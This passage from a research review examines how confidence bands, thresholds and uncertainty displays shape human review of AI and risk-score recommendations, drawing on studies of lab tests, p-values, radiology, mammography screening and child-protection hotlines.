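Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, asked 1,618 American adults to imagine receiving results from three blood tests. Each result first appeared slightly outside the standard range and then far outside it. Participants saw the results on one of four number lines:

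- a plain line showing only the standard range
- coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high"
- a colour gradient that showed how far the result was from the standard range
- the plain line with an extra mark labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here"

The researchers call the extra mark a harm anchor. It works like a decision threshold because it shows where a result starts to need urgent action. On the test for ALT, a liver enzyme, the slightly abnormal result was 80 and the harm anchor was 160. The table shows how urgent people considered the slightly abnormal results, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the percentage who would urgently contact a doctor or go to hospital.

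| Test | Plain line | Coloured blocks | Gradient | Harm anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT (liver): urgency | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.56 | 3.08 |
| ALT: would seek urgent care | 55.8% | 58.1% | 48.2% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine (kidney): urgency | 4.09 | 3.99 | 3.91 | 3.52 |
| Creatinine: would seek urgent care | 56.7% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Platelets (blood clotting): urgency | 3.72 | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.66 |
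| Platelets: would seek urgent care | 50.0% | 53.3% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

On the liver and kidney tests, people saw results as significantly less urgent with the harm anchor than with any other display. Coloured blocks had almost no effect compared with the plain line, even though they labelled the results as borderline. The anchor had little effect on the platelet test. It also didn't significantly change how people rated the extreme results, so it hadn't just reduced concern across the board.

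Part of the effect may come from the anchor's wording, which told people that many doctors would not be worried. That is reassuring wherever the mark appears. The experiment also had no results just short of or just past the anchor. The extreme ALT result, for example, was 360, more than twice the anchor. So the anchor may have moved the abrupt change in urgency from the edge of the standard range to a more sensible place without making people's judgments any more gradual.

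*Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Scherer and colleagues in which people judged urgency more accurately when they saw only a goal range than when they saw both a goal range and a standard range. A display for AI users could also make judgments less accurate if it drew several band edges as well as the one threshold at which the recommended action changes.

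The participants were members of the public reacting to imaginary results. The harm anchor led them to seek less help, which was the right response to a mildly abnormal value. A professional who sees that a case is far from the threshold might sensibly give it less time too, but the participants in this experiment were not reviewing cases and had no other evidence to consult.

### The cliff effect in statistics

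Even people trained to work with numbers can treat a threshold as a sharp divide. Researchers often use a p-value to report how surprising their data would be if a treatment had no effect, and by convention they call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05. The cliff effect is the abrupt drop in people's confidence in a result when p rises above 0.05.

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, surveyed academics, including some who had published in leading medical and economics journals. Many focused on whether p was above or below 0.05, even when a question was only about the people in the study and the p-value was irrelevant. Training may be partly responsible, since statistics courses teach the cut-off. McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, found that statisticians also tended to judge evidence by which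 side of 0.05 the p-value fell on.

Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, tested whether a less abrupt picture would help. They showed 113 researchers invented results from a trial of a drug and asked how confident they were that it increased body weight. The participants answered on a slider from zero to full confidence. They saw results with eight different p-values in each of four formats:

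- text giving the p-value and a 95% confidence interval
- a classic drawing of the interval, with a bar at each end
- a gradient, with a solid 95% interval that faded out beyond its ends
- a "violin", which also faded and was widest near the average

The main comparison was between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06. In the version with 200 patients, the settings imply that the average effect fell only from 0.44 to 0.40. The lower end of the interval crossed zero, moving from about 0.02 to −0.02.

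With the classic interval, estimated confidence dropped by 0.29, nearly a third of the scale. The softer edges of the gradient and the violin reduced the drop to 0.15. The drop for text was between these, closer to the classic interval. Participants who worked in statistics or machine learning had the largest drops.

The classic interval is particularly relevant to threshold displays because it shows exactly how close its end is to zero, and participants still reacted sharply when the interval crossed zero. Showing how close a case is to a threshold may therefore not be enough to make people treat borderline cases alike. But Helske and colleagues measured stated confidence, without asking participants to choose an action or letting them look for more evidence. A smaller drop in confidence might not change how long someone spends on a case.

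### Showing AI users the threshold

None of these studies tested whether people reviewing AI recommendations look more closely when they can see the threshold or how far a case is from it. The closest is Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which compared exact probabilities with a three-level stoplight and found no real difference. Only the exact probabilities let people work out how far a statement was from 50%.

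That result leaves the question open, because 49% and 51% fell in the same stoplight band. People might have treated them differently if the display had put a boundary between bands at 50%. The scale also had no marked threshold, and participants received no recommendation like the one Kentucky's judges received.

A direct test would show reviewers the same borderline cases with a coloured band, an exact score, or a score beside a marked threshold. It should record how long reviewers spend and what evidence they consult, as well as what they decide, because decisions could vary more smoothly with the score even if reviewers examined the cases no more closely. It should also vary the threshold. If a case at 0.51 gets more attention only when the threshold is 0.50, reviewers are responding to how close the score is to the threshold, not just to the score itself.

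Until someone runs such a test, we can only infer the likely effects on AI users from other fields. The court studies involve professionals and real consequences, so they make it plausible that labels and default actions produce jumps in decisions. The evidence that a visible threshold makes reviewers more careful near it is much weaker. Harm anchors changed how urgent people thought a result was, and gradients changed how confident researchers felt, but neither experiment measured how closely people reviewed cases.

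### The case for a visible cut-off

A jump in outcomes at a threshold isn't necessarily a fault, because any fixed rule for an all-or-nothing action, such as requiring money bail, must treat some similar cases differently. If the threshold weren't displayed, each reviewer would have to choose their own, and two people with the same score could get different outcomes depending on who handled their case.

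Discretion can make this worse. In the Virginia courts where the risk score had the most influence, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. If every judge followed the same rule, that difference would disappear, but Black defendants would still have higher scores on average.

Cut-offs also save time, because a judge on a short phone call can take in a label like "moderate" at once. If the threshold weighs the possible errors correctly, following it in a borderline case does little harm on average. But a defendant with 14 points may stay in jail while a nearly identical defendant with 13 goes home, and the one in jail may not see the harm as small, even if the designer does.

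A published cut-off can also make an organisation answerable for its choices. Albright calculates that a threshold of 4 points would have matched the 32% of defendants whom Kentucky judges were already releasing without money bail. The state chose 14, and so recommended such release for 90% of defendants. Anyone who disagreed could see that choice and argue with it. Virginia's sentencing commission monitors how often judges follow its guidelines, and since 2009 the state has formally considered this when deciding whether to reappoint them.

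If Albright is right about blame, a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear from being wrong, and so perhaps less reason to examine the case. Requiring a reason only for overrides adds to this imbalance, because the judge must explain disagreement but not agreement.

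## When are bands read as more reliable than they are?

The less accurate a label is, the riskier it is to follow without examining the case. The fact-checkers and the students who chose vehicles saw confidence figures that matched the outcomes, but reviewers at work can't always count on that.

### Confidence that is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the "AI" to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

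On eight puzzles, the label suited the answer: high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was the other way round, and on the remaining five the confidence was medium. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the first group of puzzles and by 2 points on the second. (The abstract gives these gains as "+20%" and "+2%", but they are differences between the share of right answers before and after the advice.)

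People who started with a wrong answer usually switched to the AI's right one if it was labeled "highly confident", but usually kept their own if it was labeled "slightly confident". People who started with the right answer mostly resisted wrong advice, but followed it more often when it was labeled "highly confident".

Fregosi and colleagues use the terms loosely when they call the two groups of puzzles calibrated and miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%. The experiment measures the harm done by high-confidence errors and low-confidence right answers, whatever causes them. It doesn't compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one, since every participant used the same system. Everyone also got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from the puzzles themselves.

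It is also unclear whether participants noticed the mismatch. The paper describes them as unaware of it, but nobody seems to have asked them directly. They rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label matched the answer (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and the researchers suggest that people sensed something was wrong. Whether the label showed high or low confidence made about five times as much difference to the ratings (2.48 against 1.87).

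*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Its 126 participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one identified the mismatch. Most of the others thought the confidence was about right.

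They could hardly have done better, because even with feedback, seven right answers out of ten would fit a true accuracy of 60%, 70% or 80%.

In a second experiment with 126 new people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on every practice photograph. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. The table shows how all six groups did on 30 further photographs, using the study's own measures of over-reliance and under-reliance.

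| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback? | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Without a warning, a ten-point error in the AI's stated confidence, in either direction, removed around 40% of the benefit of the advice, and a warning barely helped. People who knew that the AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, which looks like a shift in response bias toward rejecting advice. They also came to trust its answers less, though the answers were as accurate as before.

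The wording of the warning may be part of the cause. Its example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% stated confidence that is right 70% of the time, which is twice the actual gap. But this can't explain the results for the group with the underconfident AI. They had been told that the AI was more accurate than its stated confidence, and still rejected about as much of its correct advice as people who got no warning.

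An overstated percentage can also affect how sure reviewers are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI stated. This helps overconfident people when the AI states less confidence than they have. When it states more, they become even more overconfident and so less likely to notice that a case needs checking.

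### When exaggeration helps

One experiment suggests the opposite. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people two-choice questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw advice as a second mark, and could then move their own. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, used as a stand-in for an AI, and was roughly calibrated. Participants changed their answers only about half the time.

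From these data, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a model of how people react to advice and used it to work out which displayed confidence would lead to the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the answer that the advice favours (the natural logarithm of its odds), the display shows

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence figure does not change. A larger α exaggerates high confidence more than low, and β raises the minimum. New participants saw either the original advice or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from the researchers' university.

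This is likely because people give advice too little weight. Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure of "yes", an AI is 80% sure of "no", and both figures are accurate and rest on independent evidence. The odds are 7 to 3 for "yes" and 4 to 1 for "no", so "no" is the better answer, at about 63%. A reviewer who counts only half of the AI's log-odds treats 4 to 1 as 2 to 1 and stays with "yes". If the screen shows 94% instead (odds of 16 to 1, or α = 2), the same reviewer treats the odds as 4 to 1 and correctly switches to "no".

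But an exaggerated confidence figure can mislead a reviewer who already gives the AI its proper weight, even though it corrects one who gives the AI too little. If a reviewer is 90% sure of "yes" (odds of 9 to 1) and the AI is 80% sure of "no" (4 to 1), the reviewer should keep their answer. If the screen exaggerates the AI's confidence to 94% (about 16 to 1), the reviewer switches and is more likely to be wrong.

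The effect of exaggerated confidence also depends on how much more accurate the advice is than the person. In the four tasks, the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. Li and colleagues' participants, who lost accuracy when the AI overstated its confidence, were nearly as accurate as their AI (65% against 70%). Exaggerating confidence by formula also keeps cases in the same order, so advice that is more likely to be right still looks more certain, but Fregosi and colleagues' script didn't preserve that order.

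The formula has a serious drawback for anyone who wants closer review of doubtful cases. With β = 1, the display never shows less than 73%, even when the advice is no better than a coin toss, and the β that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted was large. Reviewers might make better decisions on average, but nothing on the screen would look doubtful enough to check. The researchers say their method can mislead users and isn't ready for practical use. They didn't test it with experts or study whether people would learn to discount the inflated figures.

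### A percentage from 40 cases

A developer who wants to label a band honestly still has to estimate how accurate it is. Suppose the system was right on 36 of the 40 test cases in its top band, and the screen therefore says "90%". If p is the share that was right, n is the number of cases and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval for the true accuracy (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

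When 36 of 40 cases are right, this gives a range of 77% to 96%. With 360 right out of 400, the range would narrow to between 87% and 93%.

A band labeled 90% may be right 96% of the time in one situation and 77% in another, which can change what a reviewer should do. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the system's, should usually defer to the band in the first situation and overrule it in the second.

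The average can also hide a group for which the band is useless. If 32 of the 40 cases were common moles and all four errors were among the eight rare ones, the system was right on every common mole but only half the rare ones. Eight cases are also too few to say much about rare moles, since the interval for 4 out of 8 runs from 22% to 78%. A dermatologist who sees "90%" on a rare mole can't tell from that figure that the system did worse on rare moles or that so few were tested.

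*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a study by Liou and colleagues of a malnutrition model in use at a large healthcare system. They found that the model's calibration had drifted and was biased for some groups of patients, so it had to be recalibrated.

### When the patients or treatments change

A band can become inaccurate when the cases change, even if it was based on a large test set. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) applied models built on heart transplants from 2000 to 2016 to transplants from 2020 to 2022. Every model overstated the risk of dying within a year. Depending on the model, 64 to 92 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted, probably because treatment and donor selection had improved.

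If the melanoma model had drifted as far as the worst of these, a mole marked 12% would have about an 8% chance of being melanoma. The software would recommend a biopsy even though the actual risk was below its 10% threshold.

*Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* also found that a widely used type of score for a kidney disease overestimated the five-year risk in its intermediate, higher and highest groups once patients were receiving new drugs. The same risk label then meant a lower risk than it had before.

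Models can also understate risk, so reviewers can't simply discount every figure. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will have a long hospital stay after aortic surgery. It was almost perfectly calibrated on patients from the original hospital but seriously underestimated the risk at another one. If it understated the odds by the same factor for every patient there, that factor was about five, so a stated 10% risk would have meant about 36%.

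These failures are easy to miss because a model can keep ranking patients well after its percentages have become inaccurate. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports how a thyroid-cancer model performed at a new site. When comparing a patient who developed the outcome with one who didn't, the model gave the first patient the higher risk nearly 90% of the time. But only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 it predicted. It also exaggerated the differences between patients, since a tenfold difference in stated odds corresponded to roughly a twofold difference in observed odds.

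Recalibration doesn't always carry over to new data. In *Split the Labor* (2026), one tenth of the cases had a predicted probability of 2% and an observed rate of 9%. Recalibrating on older data slightly worsened performance on newer cases, and the researchers decided to use the scores only to rank cases. They note that they tried only one method. In the kidney-disease prediction paper that cites Liou and colleagues, recalibration reduced the models' measured calibration error to zero but failed on 100 patients from another source. That test was deliberately harsh, because far fewer of these patients had the disease and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing.

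### Pictures that divide people

A confidence score can accurately reflect whether an answer is correct without indicating whether people would disagree about it. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image-recognition models with human labels for two sets of pictures. Up to ten people had labelled the emotion on each of 3,572 faces in the first set, and about 50 people had labelled each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles in the second.

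The models' uncertainty correlated only loosely with human disagreement (0.24 to 0.55). All eight models gave the same answer on a third of the faces and half of the other pictures, even though people were divided. A high cut-off didn't remove these cases. Among faces with an average model score above 0.95, human disagreement was still 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.247 across all faces.

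Singh and Pakrashi's figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that model uncertainty shouldn't be trusted by default in high-stakes decisions. Of the 5,044 animal and vehicle pictures on which people split and the models agreed, a majority of the models mislabelled 8. The models were confident because they could classify the pictures correctly. About 50 people labelled each picture, and even one dissenting vote counted as a split.

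The faces give more reason to worry, because an expression has no right answer apart from what people think it shows. Model disagreement did help to predict errors. Among faces on which people split, most models were wrong on 9% (103 of 1,195) when the models agreed and 36% when they disagreed. But an "error" here meant a mismatch with the majority vote. A reviewer who sees "high confidence: sad" won't know that three people in ten saw a neutral face. In similar judgments, such as whether a post is abusive, a high-confidence band can lead reviewers to treat a question as settled when the organisation would have wanted people to discuss it.

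Even a display that names the source of its uncertainty may mislead people. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Uncertainty from randomness in the data and uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge both made people rely on the AI less, but randomness had the stronger effect. Ideally, the gaps would have the stronger effect, because they are the only one of the two that a person might fill.

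### Ranges read as limits

People, even experts, often misinterpret numbers and pictures of uncertainty, according to the research that Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) review in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Adding an uncertainty interval may therefore not correct false precision.

The best-known example is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws ahead of a storm. It shows where the storm's centre will probably go, but the centre leaves it roughly a third of the time. Broad and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season*, describe how residents misread the cone, for example by treating its edge as a hard limit and assuming that places outside it were safe. The cone also doesn't show how far from the centre the wind and flooding will reach.

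Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe a different mistake, in which people don't realise that the display shows uncertainty. Some people who see a forecast temperature with a range around it take the ends of the range for the day's high and low. Joslyn and Savelli call this the deterministic construal error, because people construe an uncertain forecast as definite.

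Either mistake could mislead a dermatologist who sees "12%, plausibly between 6% and 20%". The dermatologist might read 20% as a limit and rule out anything higher, although a 95% interval should miss the true value about once in 20 times and an 80% interval about once in five. Or they might read the ends as forecasts and think that 6% describes a mild course and 20% a severe one. Weather forecasts and medical displays are different, so the mistakes may not be equally common in both.

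### Fluent answers

Language models often give no percentage, so readers judge how reliable an answer is from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence. This brought people's confidence closer to the models' and made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So at least part of the problem is that readers don't get the information models have about their own reliability.

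*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extended the research beyond English to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and found models overconfident across languages, though how they express certainty varies. People can also be overconfident when they use a model to check a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), their average confidence was above 0.6 out of 1 even when their judgments were wrong, and the time they spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

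Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI's answers express doubt. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. In two of the groups with AI, half the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" or "It's not clear, but it seems like".

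People who saw plain AI answers got 63.9% right. First-person expressions of doubt raised this to 72.8%, while impersonal ones had a smaller effect that wasn't significant. People without AI got 74.2% right and were quicker, so the first-person phrases mainly offset the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

The researchers also broke the results down by whether the AI was right. The values of d′ and c below follow from their estimates.

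| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Response bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |

Within the first-person group, expressions of doubt mostly changed response bias, meaning how readily people accepted an answer. But this group was better than the plain group at telling right answers from wrong ones, even on answers that expressed no doubt. The occasional expressions of doubt may have reminded people that the system could be wrong. People in this group also reported doing their own web search on 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others, which is some evidence of closer review. However, the breakdown by correctness was exploratory, and the estimates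 are imprecise.

Kim and colleagues chose at random which of the AI's answers would express doubt, so the doubt carried no information about whether an answer was right. It lowered people's accuracy by about 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random doubt improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. A more accurate system would do better to leave doubt out unless it could express it on the answers that were likely to be wrong.

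### The errors left in the confident band

These failures matter most in cases marked as confident. Reviewers put less effort into those cases, so an error there has a good chance of going unnoticed.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. It marks 800 as high confidence, of which 40 are wrong, and 200 as uncertain, of which 70 are wrong. The table compares three ways of reviewing the 1,000 cases.

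| Review | Uncertain errors caught | High-confidence errors caught | Total caught | High-confidence errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same care everywhere: catches 40% | 28 | 16 | 44 | 24 |
| More care on uncertain cases: catches 60% of those and 20% of the rest | 42 | 8 | 50 | 32 |
| Uncertain cases only: catches 60% | 42 | 0 | 42 | 40 |

Shifting effort towards the uncertain cases catches six more errors than uniform review, but skipping the confident cases altogether catches fewer. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the uncertain cases, they need to catch only 5% of the errors in the confident cases to match uniform review.

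All errors count equally in these figures. A confident error can be worse, for instance when the system labels a melanoma harmless with high confidence and nobody follows it up. If confident errors do more than 1.75 times as much harm as the others, uniform review is better than the middle option.

The comparison also depends on the high band having a 5% error rate. With the same catch rates, the middle option beats uniform review only if fewer than 70 of the 800 confident cases (8.75%) are wrong. A developer who found 2 errors in 40 test cases would report 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%, so uniform review could easily be the better choice. With 12 errors in 240 cases, the interval runs from about 3% to just under the 8.75% break-even point.

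Those 240 cases must come from current work, because a band can become less reliable after its first test. An organisation that never reviews its high-confidence cases will have no such sample, and may first learn of the decline from someone harmed by an error.

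## What happens when professionals work with scored cases?

Most of the evidence on confidence displays comes from students and online workers, who lost at most a few cents for a wrong answer. Radiologists, child-protection workers and police examiners usually know their task far better, and their mistakes can hurt someone. Either difference could lead these professionals to use scores more carefully.

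### Radiologists who saw AI probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Two of the researchers also ran the fact-checking experiment. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of conditions such as airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They did this with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Beforehand, they read about the AI's accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a quiz.

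The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that uses only the X-ray. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the AI's and the radiologists' assessments with the average opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by that standard, but only 43% when the researchers used the average opinion of other participants instead.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' opinion. This average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability improved the radiologists' judgments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%), but made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the scale.

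An uncertain prediction should do no harm, because a radiologist can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own, which they describe with this formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading)

A radiologist who combines the AI's number with their own reading perfectly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to that reading. The participants gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b less than d), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's number as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports automation neglect in its own experiment on AI advice.

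Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse than having no AI, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. But counting the same evidence twice can make them worse. In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of a condition at 25%, while the AI gives 40%. If 15% of patients have the condition, the AI's figure nearly quadruples the odds from that base rate. But the AI is mostly reacting to the same shadow, so suppose it should raise the radiologist's odds by only a fifth, to a probability of 29%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as new evidence, even at half weight (b = 0.5), ends up at 39%, which is further from 29% than the original 25% was.

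The typical participant treated a missed condition as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies a decision threshold of 33%. At 39%, the radiologist therefore orders a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify.

Seeing the AI's probabilities added about 6 seconds to the average of 154 seconds that radiologists spent on each patient. Reading the extra numbers could account for the increase. The estimate pools all patients, so it can't show whether radiologists spent longer on the cases where the AI was unsure.

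Low effort probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The researchers offered some randomly chosen radiologists a chance to win $120 for accuracy, and this made no significant difference. Participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read these X-rays for patient care. The researchers calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better.

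### Two years with an AI flag

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. The share of flags they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

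This could mean that radiologists had learned the flags were usually right, or that they had stopped checking the flags. Diagnostic speed and patient deaths did not change, which is mildly reassuring, although the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Death rates are also an imprecise measure, because many other things affect them.

Radiologists who engaged moderately with the tool agreed with it most. Those who engaged little and those who engaged a lot both disagreed with it more, so override rates alone don't show how closely these radiologists reviewed the AI's output.

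### Who reads a mammogram, and how closely

A score can also determine how many people review a case. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The Hospitalist lists the risk bands as low (1–7), intermediate (8–9) and high (10). One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

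*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, so they include tumours that the screening missed. The table combines the counts in Healio's *Q&A* (2025) with later figures from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and epocrates. The 80.5% follows from the other numbers.

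| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers found. The evidence that AI reduced interval cancers is weaker. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the difference as a reduction, but the rates work out to about 82 women with AI and 93 without, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The trial's claim is that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

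Every examination in the comparison group had two readers, and the scores only reduced that number, leaving most examinations in the AI group with one. If the radiologists had read as they would have without AI, they should have found no more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group, and probably fewer. They must therefore have found the extra cancers largely because they read differently.

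The AI also helped readers detect suspicious areas, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes, and this may have contributed to the result. Radiologists may also have searched high-risk examinations more carefully, or been less tired because they had fewer to read. The trial tested all of these factors together. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to hide it from some readers while keeping the number of readers and the detection help the same.

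The reported time savings don't show whether radiologists reviewed cases more closely either. Health Imaging reports an interim estimate that AI saved about five months of a radiologist's time on 40,000 women. It also reports the researchers' estimate that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. If the researchers calculated the saving from that average, it reflects the number of readings, not the time spent on any particular mammogram.

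In an eye-tracking study of mammography, radiologists with AI support spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low-risk and more time on those it rated medium to high, according to *Sharper Screening*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. They also looked more at the lesions. An older study, described in AuntMinnie's *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography*, also found that radiologists took longer to read cases that the AI rated more likely to be malignant.

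These results are among the clearest signs that a score can make trained people look longer at some cases. But the AI may also have pointed to places on the image, and checking those takes time too. The eye-tracking study found no significant change in how often radiologists failed to look at a lesion, looked without recognising it, or recognised it but made the wrong decision. The extra time went to high-risk cases, which are not necessarily the ones where the AI was least sure.

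Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes a proposal to assign readers by uncertainty instead. The AI would decide alone when it was confident that cancer was present or absent, and two radiologists would read the rest. A woman whose mammogram the AI confidently rated as cancer would be recalled before any radiologist had read it, whereas MASAI's rule would assign two readers. The researchers calculated that their method would find 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, nearly the same as having two radiologists read everything. That figure reflects how cases would be assigned, and radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the uncertain ones.

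### Call screeners with the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records, including earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval if they decide not to investigate.

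After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong inputs into the model, so workers had sometimes seen scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers had taken the tool into account to some extent. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that warranted the mandatory label.

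Their decisions nevertheless followed the correct score more closely than the score shown on the screen. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of cases where that score was too low and about 30% of the others. Later visits to families suggest these were good choices. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to child welfare services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

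Workers also resisted some false alarms, though fewer than half. They investigated 57% of the cases that had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of correcting overstated risk. They may have accepted overstated scores partly because an unnecessary investigation seems the safer mistake when a child could be in danger.

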